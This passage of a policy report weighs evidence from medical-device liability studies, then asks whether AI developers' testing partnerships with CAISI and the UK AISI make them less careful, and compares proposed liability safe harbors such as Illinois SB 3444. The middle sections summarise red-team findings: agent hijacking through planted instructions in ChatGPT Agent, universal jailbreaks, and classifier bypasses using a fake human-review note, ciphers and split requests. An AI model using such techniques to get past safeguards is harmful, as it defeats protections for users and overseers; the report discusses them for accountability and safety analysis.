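| Gentry and McMichael | Devices with premarket approval | High-risk and low-risk product categories, before and after Riegel | Approvals and doctors' treatment choices |
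| Galasso and Luo | 45 leading device makers and 2,089 product categories, 1995–2020 | Product categories with and without mass litigation; devices with premarket approval and other high-risk devices, before and after Riegel | Lawsuits, new products, injury reports and patents |
| Rogers | Established device types: 12 that moved from Class III to II, and a larger group that moved from Class II to I in 1996 and 1998 | Similar device types that the FDA did not move at the time | Injury reports, recalls, patents, new firms and prices |

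### More approvals after Riegel

Gentry and McMichael found that after the Supreme Court's ruling, approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk categories. Protection from lawsuits is worth most to firms with risky products, so this suggests that manufacturers noticed the protection they had gained. Doctors' use of devices also changed, in a way consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors.

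Approvals are a poor measure of carelessness, though. A firm might have started selling a device it had previously considered too dangerous, which would be moral hazard. It might have released a device that was always worth selling but would have attracted too many lawsuits. Or, where the rules allowed a choice, it might have put a device through premarket approval rather than a lighter review to get the protection, and patients could gain from the stricter review.

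The stricter review required for immunity is also expensive. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young device companies, which put the average FDA-related cost at $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for equivalence review. A firm that paid the difference would be accepting more scrutiny before sale in return for fewer lawsuits afterward. A rise in approvals would not show whether patients were better off, because that would depend on the quality of the scrutiny, which the studies that Rabin and Picard collected give some reason to doubt.

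### What litigation does to device makers

Galasso and Luo studied mass litigation, in which federal courts gather many similar lawsuits before one judge. Sixteen of their 45 firms faced a total of 215,483 such cases. After Riegel, the chance that a firm faced mass litigation over a product category in a given year fell by about three percentage points for devices with premarket approval, compared with high-risk devices that had gone through equivalence review.

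To see what effect the threat had had, they compared problem reports about devices that firms introduced before, during and after litigation. The share of reports involving deaths or injuries was 21 percentage points lower for devices a firm introduced during litigation than for those it introduced before, and 47 points lower for those it introduced afterward. The number of serious reports also fell.

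The firms' research moved in the same direction. Galasso and Luo searched the titles and summaries of about 114,000 medical patents for words about safety or failure and found them in 6.6%. During litigation, that share rose by 1.7 percentage points in the affected areas of technology, then returned to its earlier level when the litigation ended.

A serious limitation is that they had no data on how often doctors used each device. Bad publicity might have led doctors to use a device less often or avoid using it on their sickest patients, and either could reduce reports of serious harm even if the product didn't improve. The patent results don't have this problem, but a patent that mentions safety doesn't necessarily lead to a safer device. Their Riegel comparison also covers lawsuits and new products rather than injuries. We can reasonably infer that removing most lawsuits weakened firms'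 incentive to make devices safer, but they did not observe this directly.

In a year without litigation, a firm had a 37% chance of submitting a new product to the FDA in an affected category. Active litigation lowered that chance by about 40%, typically for around seven years. Competitors' submissions in the same category fell about half as much. The firm's submissions recovered around the second year after the cases ended, and its submissions in other categories did not fall.

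The slowdown lasted as long as the litigation did, whether that was short or long, so the time it takes to improve a design can't be the only cause. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that firms worry a redesign will become evidence that the old product was defective. Liability can therefore encourage a safer design before anyone sues, then delay the next one after someone does. For devices with premarket approval, the slowdown disappeared after Riegel, possibly because the surviving lawsuits mostly concerned manufacturing flaws, which a firm can fix without changing the design.

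Galasso and Luo also found a case where a regulator weakened liability without any new law. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let the makers of about 100 kinds of device report many problems in quarterly summaries instead of one by one, to save its staff time. It did not publish the summaries, later explaining that their format didn't suit its public database. They covered 5.8 million reports, compared with 8.2 million in the public database over the same period. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but that additional unpublished reports made no difference. Plaintiffs' lawyers search the public database for products to sue over. The simpler reporting had therefore increased manufacturers' chance of escaping suit, which is one of the two weaknesses Shavell identified in liability.

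### What happened when firms lost protection

Rogers studied the opposite change. When the FDA moved devices such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I, their makers no longer had to submit new versions for review. According to Rogers, they also lost a legal defense, because many courts in the 1990s had protected the makers of Class II devices from state lawsuits. If lawsuits don't affect care, removing the review should have made these devices more dangerous or left their safety unchanged.

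Rogers compared changes in each device type with changes over the same years in similar types that the FDA had not moved. Relative to those similar types, reports of hospitalization fell by 61% to 71% and reports of death by 40% to 70%, though the evidence on deaths is weaker. The chance that at least one new patent in a device type emphasized safety roughly doubled. Recalls did not differ at first, but from about the seventh year they fell below those in the comparison group, eventually by about half.

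The 12 device types that moved from Class III to Class II are a useful contrast because their makers got a lighter review but kept their legal protection. New patents and device submissions more than doubled. Safety did not improve. Hospitalizations rose in Rogers's preferred comparison, but the other comparisons were too imprecise to confirm the increase, and 12 device types are too few to conclude much more.

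Two further results suggest that liability caused the improvement in the low-risk devices. Rogers divided publicly traded manufacturers into three groups by their assets. Among the larger firms, the chance of a safety-related patent rose by more than 150%. The smaller firms responded less, and their serious injuries also fell less. Shavell's account predicts this weaker response, for the same reason that the firm with $40 million in the example spends nothing on care. Rogers suggests requiring firms below a certain size to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at risk would check their safety.

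The other result comes from 2015, when the FDA stopped reviewing more than 200 Class II device types. Their makers had mostly lost their legal protection already. This time injuries and recalls did not change significantly. New firms entered these markets even faster than in the 1990s, so competition alone is unlikely to explain the earlier gains.

The size of those gains is hard to believe. Before the change, the average device type had about one report of hospitalization every seven years. The preferred estimate is a fall of 1.77 reports a year, more than ten times the starting level. The estimate can exceed the starting level only because reports about the comparison devices rose steeply. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' own reports in 1996, the year of the first large move to Class I, and Rogers accepts that this probably exaggerates the early drop. But reports from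 other sources also fell, and the pattern held for the 15 device types where Rogers could divide injuries by the number of medical procedures. The direction of the result is therefore more convincing than the percentages.

The timing of the legal change raises another doubt. In 1996, Medtronic v. Lohr weakened the protection of Class II devices, including some that Rogers used for comparison. By 1998, when the FDA moved the next large batch to Class I, the makers of those devices had less protection to lose. Rogers's explanation requires them to have kept a useful defense for some time after Lohr, at least in some courts. The pattern among larger firms and the 2015 result both support this explanation, but neither measures what defense a firm had.

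The FDA also picked these devices because they looked safe. One condition for the 1998 group was that nobody had reported a death in the preceding years. Rogers estimated that reported problems became less serious after a move to Class I only for device types that had been around for about 63 years or more. For a move from Class III to Class II, the threshold was about 30 years. Neither the firm nor the regulator yet knows all the ways a newer product can fail, so losing the review may do more harm than extra liability can prevent.

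The evidence on safety therefore comes from established, mostly low-risk devices and from the leading firms in one American industry. It supports the view that a large firm becomes more careful when it has more to lose in court, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many injuries a given protection would cause. Concluding that AI developers would respond the same way requires a separate argument.

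### The case that lawsuits add cost but not safety

Tomas Philipson, Eric Sun and Dana Goldman took the contrary view on drugs in a 2010 chapter, *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*. They argued that where an agency already requires a high level of safety, adding liability can raise costs without making the product safer.

The worked example shows how this could happen. If the regulator requires $2 million of care, the firm spends that much with or without lawsuits, so liability doesn't change the product. But the firm expects to pay $2.4 million in damages, plus legal fees, and will try to recover the money through higher prices. The damages have value because they compensate victims, but the legal fees do not. If the higher price leads some patients to go without a useful drug, liability has made them worse off.

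Liability can also fall on a firm that earns too little from a product to justify the risk. Galasso and Luo cite several vaccine makers that left the market in the 1970s and 1980s, probably because their profits were small compared with what they might have to pay. When a firm has too few assets to pay claims, the risk can also become too high for its suppliers. After a maker of jaw implants filed for bankruptcy, patients turned to DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. According to Galasso and Luo's earlier research, large suppliers then withdrew from the market for permanent implants, and innovation there fell sharply.

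This conflicts with the device studies less than it may seem to. Equivalence review demands far less than the approval of a new drug, so lawsuits had more room to improve the safety of Class II devices. If a drug's dangers appear in the trials that the FDA requires, the agency may already be demanding as much care as a jury would, and Philipson and colleagues are probably right that liability adds little. Their argument is weaker for dangers that emerge after approval. The company then has to decide how hard to investigate early reports and how soon to warn doctors, and the trials it ran years earlier don't determine either choice.

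## Judging whether work with AI safety institutes makes developers less careful

The manufacturers in the device studies had a legal defense to gain or lose, and researchers could compare injuries before and after that change. AI developers get no such defense from working with CAISI or AISI, so nobody can make the same comparison for them. Cooperation could still make them less careful. It might lower the damages they expect to pay, or reassure the public enough to reduce pressure on them. They might rely on government testers for work they used to do themselves. An institute that depends on a company for access might also hesitate to criticize it.

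### What the developers agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, in August 2024. Each memorandum of understanding would give the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

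The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 are more closely tied to national security. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the model can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. Companies decide for themselves whether to change a product in response.

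By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, or about two a month since the first agreements. Later in May, the Commerce Department took down its page about the new agreements without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, though CAISI kept operating.

AISI has about 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. But AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star. An earlier CyberScoop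 article, *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, listed training data among the things OpenAI and Anthropic had shared, but neither company mentioned it in its own account.

### What the 2025 tests found

OpenAI and Anthropic published those accounts in September 2025, after about a year of testing by both institutes. Much of the work was red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as a criminal or a spy would.

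CAISI's best-documented finding concerned ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the AI will read, and the combined attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on any website where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

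From May to August, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers models with some restrictions removed and unreleased versions of the safeguards, let them read the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work for many harmful requests. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, the company changed product settings, enforced some policies differently, and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that screen messages for harmful content.

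Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, the classifiers' scores, and documents on known weaknesses. The testers got past an early version by adding a false note that a person had reviewed the material. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness so general that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

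These are substantial results, but the companies' accounts leave gaps. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released version, so customers were exposed until OpenAI fixed the flaws. OpenAI did not say how many of AISI's reports it had fully resolved. Toward the end of testing, AISI could apparently still find universal jailbreaks, though this took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using one recent jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

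### How each side describes the testing

OpenAI wrote that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems". Anthropic said the institutes' work had "materially improved the security of our systems". It also lists evaluations by both institutes on its public page of voluntary commitments.

The institutes have been more guarded. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release". They tested an early version that did not have all the protections planned for the public one, for a limited period and in only three areas: biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. That version also had trouble using software tools, so a better-adjusted one might have proved more capable.

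AISI had taken the same position from the start. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) said that AISI's evaluations were not comprehensive, that it did not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it was not responsible for companies' release decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* judged the science "too nascent" for AISI's tests to serve as certification.

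The companies' statements are consistent with all of this, because a system can become more secure and still be unsafe. OpenAI also described its work with CAISI on agents as a preliminary step. But neither company's 2025 post repeats the disclaimers. A customer who reads only one of the posts learns that government experts tested and improved the product, but learns nothing about the risks they did not examine.

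The institutes could have supplied what was missing, but they published only short notices. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both refer readers to the companies' websites for the findings. AISI's notice omits its conclusion that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger, so readers have to rely on OpenAI for it. On the checklist for public claims of government review, the companies did well on access and repairs but poorly on what remained unfixed.

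### Lower expected damages

If developers expected testing by AI safety institutes to reduce what they pay in court, some of them would probably cite it in court filings as proof of reasonable care. Judges might accept the argument, and insurers might charge tested firms less. The most convincing evidence would be an internal memo showing that a developer counted on these savings when it set its safety budget, because lawyers can raise a defense that had no influence on how engineers worked.

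Under current law, voluntary testing gives developers little assured legal protection. It does not preempt a state lawsuit, and in a negligence case it is at most one piece of evidence that the developer was careful. But if CAISI reports a flaw and the developer releases the model without fixing it, an injured person can argue that the developer knew of the danger. That makes a finding of negligence more likely, and perhaps punitive damages too.

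The earlier example of a firm facing a $200 million accident shows roughly how large the legal benefit would have to be to make a firm less careful. The second million dollars of care prevented $1.6 million of expected harm, so the firm will spend it as long as it expects to pay more than 62.5% of the harm it causes. Testing that cut its expected damages by a tenth would not stop it from spending that million. Real precautions come in smaller steps, so a firm might drop a few that were barely worth buying, but it would keep most of them.

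Developers' requests to lawmakers are more of a concern. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wants a stronger CAISI that would shift safety toward preventing harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward" (Lehane, July 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). The company had already asked California to accept a federal testing agreement as meeting the state's requirements. Neither was a request for immunity from lawsuits, and Lehane also supported independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. But if legislators reduced liability in return for testing, developers would have the kind of protection that the device studies give reason to worry about.

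### Public reassurance

An experiment could show whether government testing reassures people more than it should. Researchers would tell some customers only that a government institute had tested a model and tell others exactly what the institute had tested. They would then compare how much each group trusted the product and how much they checked it themselves. Researchers would also need evidence that developers spend less on safety when customers stop asking about it to establish moral hazard.

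Commentators have found the first effect plausible. Raconteur, a British business publication, suggested that corporate buyers may at first have taken AISI's work as reassurance, and reminded them that they still had to check how an AI service behaves. When OpenAI offered the American institute early access to its models, Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, expected a government "stamp of approval" to help the company win trust. The institutes say they do not give such approval. Neither writer measured what customers did.

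AISI's results are often too unflattering to reassure readers. The Star reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In the spring of 2026, AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

An agreement with CAISI should also do little to change a customer's opinion of a developer. Edelman considered a seal useful only if good sites were more likely than bad ones to have it. By May 2026, five leading developers had agreements, so the least careful of them could make the same claim as the most careful.

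The risk comes from customers who assume that a tested model must have met some standard. The government has made that mistake easier by keeping even the metrics in its testing framework secret, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Without a published standard, neither developers nor critics can prove whether a model passed.

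### Less internal checking

To find out whether companies let government testers replace their own, an outsider would need to know how many people, how much computing power and how many weeks each company devoted to testing each kind of risk in the years before and after it began working with an institute. If a company cut back on cyber and biological testing, which the institutes also do, but kept up its work in areas they don't test, the institutes' involvement would be the likely cause.

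The public figures fall far short of that. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards, but a single total does not show whether the company would have done more without AISI. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and cybersecurity, told CyberScoop that commercial models had become harder to jailbreak with each release. This makes a general decline in care less likely, though safeguards can improve while a company does less of its own checking.

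The limits of the institutes' testing should discourage companies from relying on it. AISI calls itself a secondary check, and its researchers often have only a short time with a model before launch. A company that stopped looking for flaws itself would know that it was releasing models with many unexamined risks.

The UK AI Security Institute expects its work to make developers more careful. Its *Early lessons* describes independent evaluations as a critical part of encouraging developers to make their best efforts on safety. This is plausible, because engineers who know that skilled outsiders will attack their safeguards next month have a reason to attack them first. Whether this effect outweighs any temptation to rely on the outsiders is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between companies.

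Events in September 2026 offered a rough test. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on September 22. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from Britain's AISI until American officials had reviewed them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The administration had reversed its request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

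If those reports are right, the companies released the models without AISI's usual pre-release testing, which they evidently did not consider essential. Their own checks may have been thorough enough, or they may treat outside checks as optional. Researchers could help settle this by comparing the flaws later found in these models with those in models AISI had tested before release. But a few models launched on one day would be a very small sample, and American officials may have tested them in the meantime.

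### Reluctance to criticize a partner

In 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce made CAISI both an evaluator of companies' models and "industry's primary point of contact" within the government. Because the companies can withdraw, CAISI's testers have a reason to avoid embarrassing them. A draft finding that an institute softened or dropped after a company complained would be clear evidence that testers do this. Outsiders who can't see drafts can compare what the institutes publish about their partners with what they publish about other developers.

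The way flaws in different developers' models became public gives some grounds for suspicion. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and the headline of the first mentioned "shortcomings and risks". In July 2026, CAISI and AISI reported that the safeguards on another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had not prevented it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited that finding in a letter to the commerce secretary. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed the flaws that the institutes found in their systems in 2025 in their own posts.

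There are innocent explanations for the difference. Moonshot released Kimi K3 for anyone to download, so the institutes did not need the company's cooperation. The administration had also told CAISI, in its AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Publishing a flaw in ChatGPT before it was fixed would have helped attackers.

The institutes have also published results on their partners' models. In May 2024, AISI would not name the companies whose models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. By the end of that year, the two institutes had issued joint reports on named models, including one on o1 and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

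However, the o1 report measured abilities, which are less embarrassing for a developer than broken safeguards. It found that o1 could solve 45% of 40 hacking challenges within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. A company may be happy to have its model known as powerful. AISI's staff also told a newspaper how quickly they had broken into OpenAI's latest chatbot, which is a better sign of independence.

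Personal ties could also make testers lenient, since AISI recruits from the companies it tests and some staff regard their time there as a "tour of duty". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic but sold his shares after joining, before the company's value rose enormously. The sale removed an obvious conflict of interest, but a junior researcher could still be influenced by the prospect of a job at a company they test.

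In the United States, the documented pressure to keep quiet came from the White House. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser in a letter to let CAISI publish its research where possible. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted CAISI silenced, since the company had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the pause became public.

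The effect on the public is much the same as if CAISI were protecting its partners, because a developer can mention the testing in its announcements while the testers cannot publish a different account. CAISI has also been in a poor position to resist. Khanna recounted that one leader lasted four days in spring 2026 and the next resigned after three months.

### Repaired flaws and a delayed launch

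The best evidence against moral hazard is how the companies have responded to bad news. In 2025 they gave testers what they needed to find embarrassing flaws, then fixed many of those flaws, some before release. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a full public release of Mythos and first gave the model to a limited group of companies and organizations to look for security flaws. It released a public version with additional guardrails in June, according to Gizmodo. A company that had left safety to the government would have had less reason to delay the launch.

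Whether work with the institutes makes companies less careful depends on what the companies would have done without them, which cannot be determined from the repairs or the delay. Suppose a new model has 100 serious flaws and the company, working alone, finds 80. An institute then finds half of whatever the company missed.

| Hypothetical case | Found by the company | Found by the institute | Left in the model |
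|---|---|---|---|
| No institute | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Institute tests, company checks as before | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Institute tests, company checks less | 60 | 20 | 20 |

If the company relaxes, the institute finds twice as many flaws as it otherwise would have, but the public is no safer than it would be without the institute. A long list of repairs could therefore come from a careful company or a careless one. To tell which, an outsider would have to know how many of the flaws the company would have found by itself before the institute was involved.

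The Mythos delay is better evidence because it concerned cyberattacks. Moral hazard would probably appear first in cyber and biological testing, where a company has the most reason to expect someone else to catch its mistakes. But the delay was a single decision, and it doesn't show outsiders how thorough Anthropic's own testing of the model had been. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for caution, because a cyberattack using its model could have driven customers away.

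As of early December 2026, it is plausible but unproven that institute testing makes developers less careful, and the testing has led to real improvements. The more immediate danger is that people will read too much into claims of government testing and nobody will correct them. The institutes could reduce this danger without any change in liability law.

### Practices that would limit the risk

The easiest safeguard is to require developers to include a standard, agreed statement whenever they cite a test. It would give the model version, the test dates and the risks examined, and say that the institute does not certify systems as safe. AISI and CAISI have already written most of this in their own reports, and American securities law requires a similar statement on the cover of a prospectus. The statement would reveal no findings, so it should not make companies less candid. But a company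 that takes part mainly for the publicity might offer less access if the wording made that publicity less valuable. The institutes would also have to spend time checking press releases.

Publishing the scope of each test and its unresolved findings would help more. A one-page summary could state what access the testers had, how many serious flaws they found, and how many were still unresolved when the company released the model. Such a summary would have answered the main questions left by the companies' 2025 posts.

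Publishing a dated record of unrepaired flaws would carry risks, since attackers could use the flaws and a plaintiff's lawyer could use the record. A company worried about either might withhold the kind of information that made the 2025 testing so productive, such as Anthropic's documents on known weaknesses or the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors. An institute could protect users by publishing only the number and severity of the flaws at first and adding details after the repair, but this would not remove the company's legal exposure. AISI also keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of its tests, which limits how precisely it can describe what it did.

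Retesting matters because a claim about one version can persist after that version has been replaced, as Tesla's did. In *Early lessons*, the UK AI Security Institute proposed retesting a system after a major update, after new tools are added, or after extra training for a particular field. It also proposed retesting when outsiders discover new ways to draw out a model's abilities or get around its safeguards.

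The main burden of retesting is time. AISI estimated that a light, automated test takes one to two weeks, including the report, and that the most intensive kind takes several weeks. If the five developers with CAISI agreements each made six significant changes a year, thirty retests of two weeks each would take sixty weeks of a team's time, on top of the work on new models. Developers would also have to reveal planned updates earlier, and some would be tempted to describe a large change as a small one. An agreement that listed which changes require a new test would make that harder.

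Freedom to report adverse results is the most valuable of these practices and the hardest to secure. An agreement could let an institute publish a finding without the developer's consent once the developer has had a set time to fix the flaw. In the United States this would not be enough, because the instruction to stop publishing came from within the government. Congress would have to protect CAISI's right to publish or have someone outside the agencies check their work.

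The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the second approach for the classified cyber assessments under President Trump's June order. That order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for which models need review and decide which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation proposes bringing in government-funded research centers that take no money from developers, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. It accepts that this would take more time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and technical staff.

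This kind of independence puts access most at risk, because a developer that expects a damaging report can decline to take part. A government could make access compulsory, as British ministers have been considering. But a legal power to demand a model would not necessarily get testers the custom configurations that OpenAI built for AISI, or the daily contact that Anthropic maintained during critical phases. The companies offered those partly because they got help in return. A company preparing to defend itself against a public report might answer only the questions it had to.

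## Writing a liability safe harbor for AI developers

Voluntary testing gives an AI developer little protection in court, but a legislature can grant protection by statute. How such a safe harbor works depends mainly on four drafting choices:

- what the developer must do to earn protection, such as publishing a safety plan, submitting to tests, passing an audit or obtaining a certificate;
- which harms and claims the protection covers;
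- whether the developer gets immunity, a presumption that it took reasonable care, or a cap on damages; and
- what ends the protection.

Immunity defeats a lawsuit even if the injured person can prove that the developer was careless. A presumption of reasonable care is much weaker, because the injured person already has to prove carelessness in a negligence case. It may change little unless the statute also requires unusually strong evidence to overcome it. A cap leaves the developer liable up to a fixed amount. The US has long limited liability for nuclear accidents this way, but nuclear operators also need licenses and must pay into insurance pools. Those pools paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication.

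### Four texts compared

| Text | What earns protection | What it covers | Form | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026 bill) | Publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, and following the protocol before release | Mass casualties or at least $1 billion in property damage | Immunity, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly | Overlapping federal requirements |
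| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | Certification by a private body that the state has approved | Personal injury and property damage | Presumption of reasonable care | Loss of the certificate |
| RISE Act (2025 federal bill) | Publishing a model card and key design specifications | Errors when a licensed professional uses AI to serve a client | Immunity, with exceptions such as fraud | Failure to keep the documents current |
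| Texas AI law (in force since January 2026) | Finding one's own violation, for example through an internal review while following the federal risk framework | State penalties under that law | Complete defense | No longer meeting those conditions |

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private organizations to set safety standards and certify AI systems that met them. The legislature did not pass it in 2025, but the idea of private verifiers has spread. In 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed a bill for a voluntary pilot program, and a federal discussion draft from June defines "independent verification organizations", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

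The safe harbor in Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act covers only AI used by professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. To qualify, a developer must publish its main design specifications and a model card, a short document on what a model is for and where it fails, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. The text on Congress.wiki preserves state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional services. As introduced, the bill also gave developers 30 days to update their documents after discovering a significant new way the product could fail. Congress had not enacted it by early December 2026.

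The RISE Act relies on the professional to catch the model's mistakes, which is sensible if the professional can check its answers. But a doctor who reasonably relies on a diagnostic tool may not be negligent, and a patient injured by the tool's error would then have nobody to sue.

The Texas law gives companies a reason to use the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary 2023 guidance on finding and managing an AI system's risks. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with the framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act had a similar defense for companies that found and fixed violations, but in May 2026 the governor signed a scaled-back law that replaced the act before it took effect (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

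These state defenses apply when the attorney general seeks penalties under the AI law, so they do not affect an injured person's ordinary negligence claim. That makes them fairly safe to grant. Following the framework is a poor basis for a stronger defense, because the framework describes a process for managing risk but does not set a safety level that a model must reach.

### What SB 3444 would protect

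SB 3444 went much further. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed it on February 4, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) applies to developers of "frontier" models, which took more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs to train. These developers would not be liable for "critical harms", which must reach a certain size and occur in one of two ways.

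The immunity would cover only harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The immunity would therefore not apply if a criminal directed a model to attack a hospital's computers, however much damage followed.

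Because of the size threshold, a careless developer would face an ordinary lawsuit over $900 million of covered damage but no liability for $1.1 billion. The developer would therefore have a reason to argue in court that its model caused more damage, while the victims would have a reason to argue that it caused less.

To earn immunity, a developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of seven subjects, including tests, risk thresholds, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. One of the seven is "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so a developer can say that it won't use any. The developer may redact trade secrets, proprietary information and anything that would compromise the model's security. No official has to approve the protocol or check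 that the developer followed it.

The wording leaves several other gaps:

- The developer has to follow its protocol only before release. It could promise to monitor the model afterward, fail to do so, and keep its immunity unless the failure was reckless.
- It need not publish anything for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risk from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.
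- It can qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. A court might decide that California's law on frontier models is similar enough, in which case the developer would get immunity in Illinois for what California already requires.

A developer could also qualify through its dealings with a government. It would have to produce a protocol like the one in the bill and either agree to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements or sign an agreement with a federal agency. That agreement must give the agency access to the developer's models, facilitate evaluations, and allow the government to release information about models already on the market. CAISI's agreements might qualify.

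The federal option comes close to protecting a developer just for taking part in a test. Immunity would not depend on the test results or on whether the agency ever published them. It is also unclear whether the developer would have to follow its own protocol, since the text refers only to having "produced" one. The developer would have to certify to the state attorney general that it had a suitable agreement, and a materially false certification would violate the act. However, the text sets no penalty for that violation and does not state that the developer would lose its immunity.

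### OpenAI changes its position

On April 9, 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of the company's global affairs team, had testified for it, warning that "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" could cause friction without improving safety much. She thought state laws could help if they led toward a common federal system. A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. PPC Land quotes both statements.

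Anthropic came out against the bill within days. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state government relations, objected that transparency laws should make powerful companies accountable, not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). It supported another bill, SB 3261, which required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Anthropic would have been eligible for the same immunity as OpenAI, so it was opposing a law that could have saved it money, but doing so also gave it a chance to contrast itself with a rival.

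Cunningham had already told Politico in mid-April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief for developers. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of the Illinois residents the group polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. An advocacy group's poll on so broad a question is weak evidence of what people think of a conditional safe harbor, but it would have worried a legislator.

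Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* was the first to report on new written testimony that OpenAI sent the Illinois Senate in mid-May. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote. She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and a path toward national standards. The company had been "silent" on the safe harbor, which some people had taken as an endorsement.

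That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. Its publication requirements are conditions for immunity, so without the immunity almost nothing in the text would oblige a developer to do anything. OpenAI's quoted statements from April don't mention liability, which fits the claim of silence, but the immunity was the bill's main legal effect, and Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". The company may have changed its mind or seen that the provision could not pass. Transformer considered both possibilities and welcomed the change either way.

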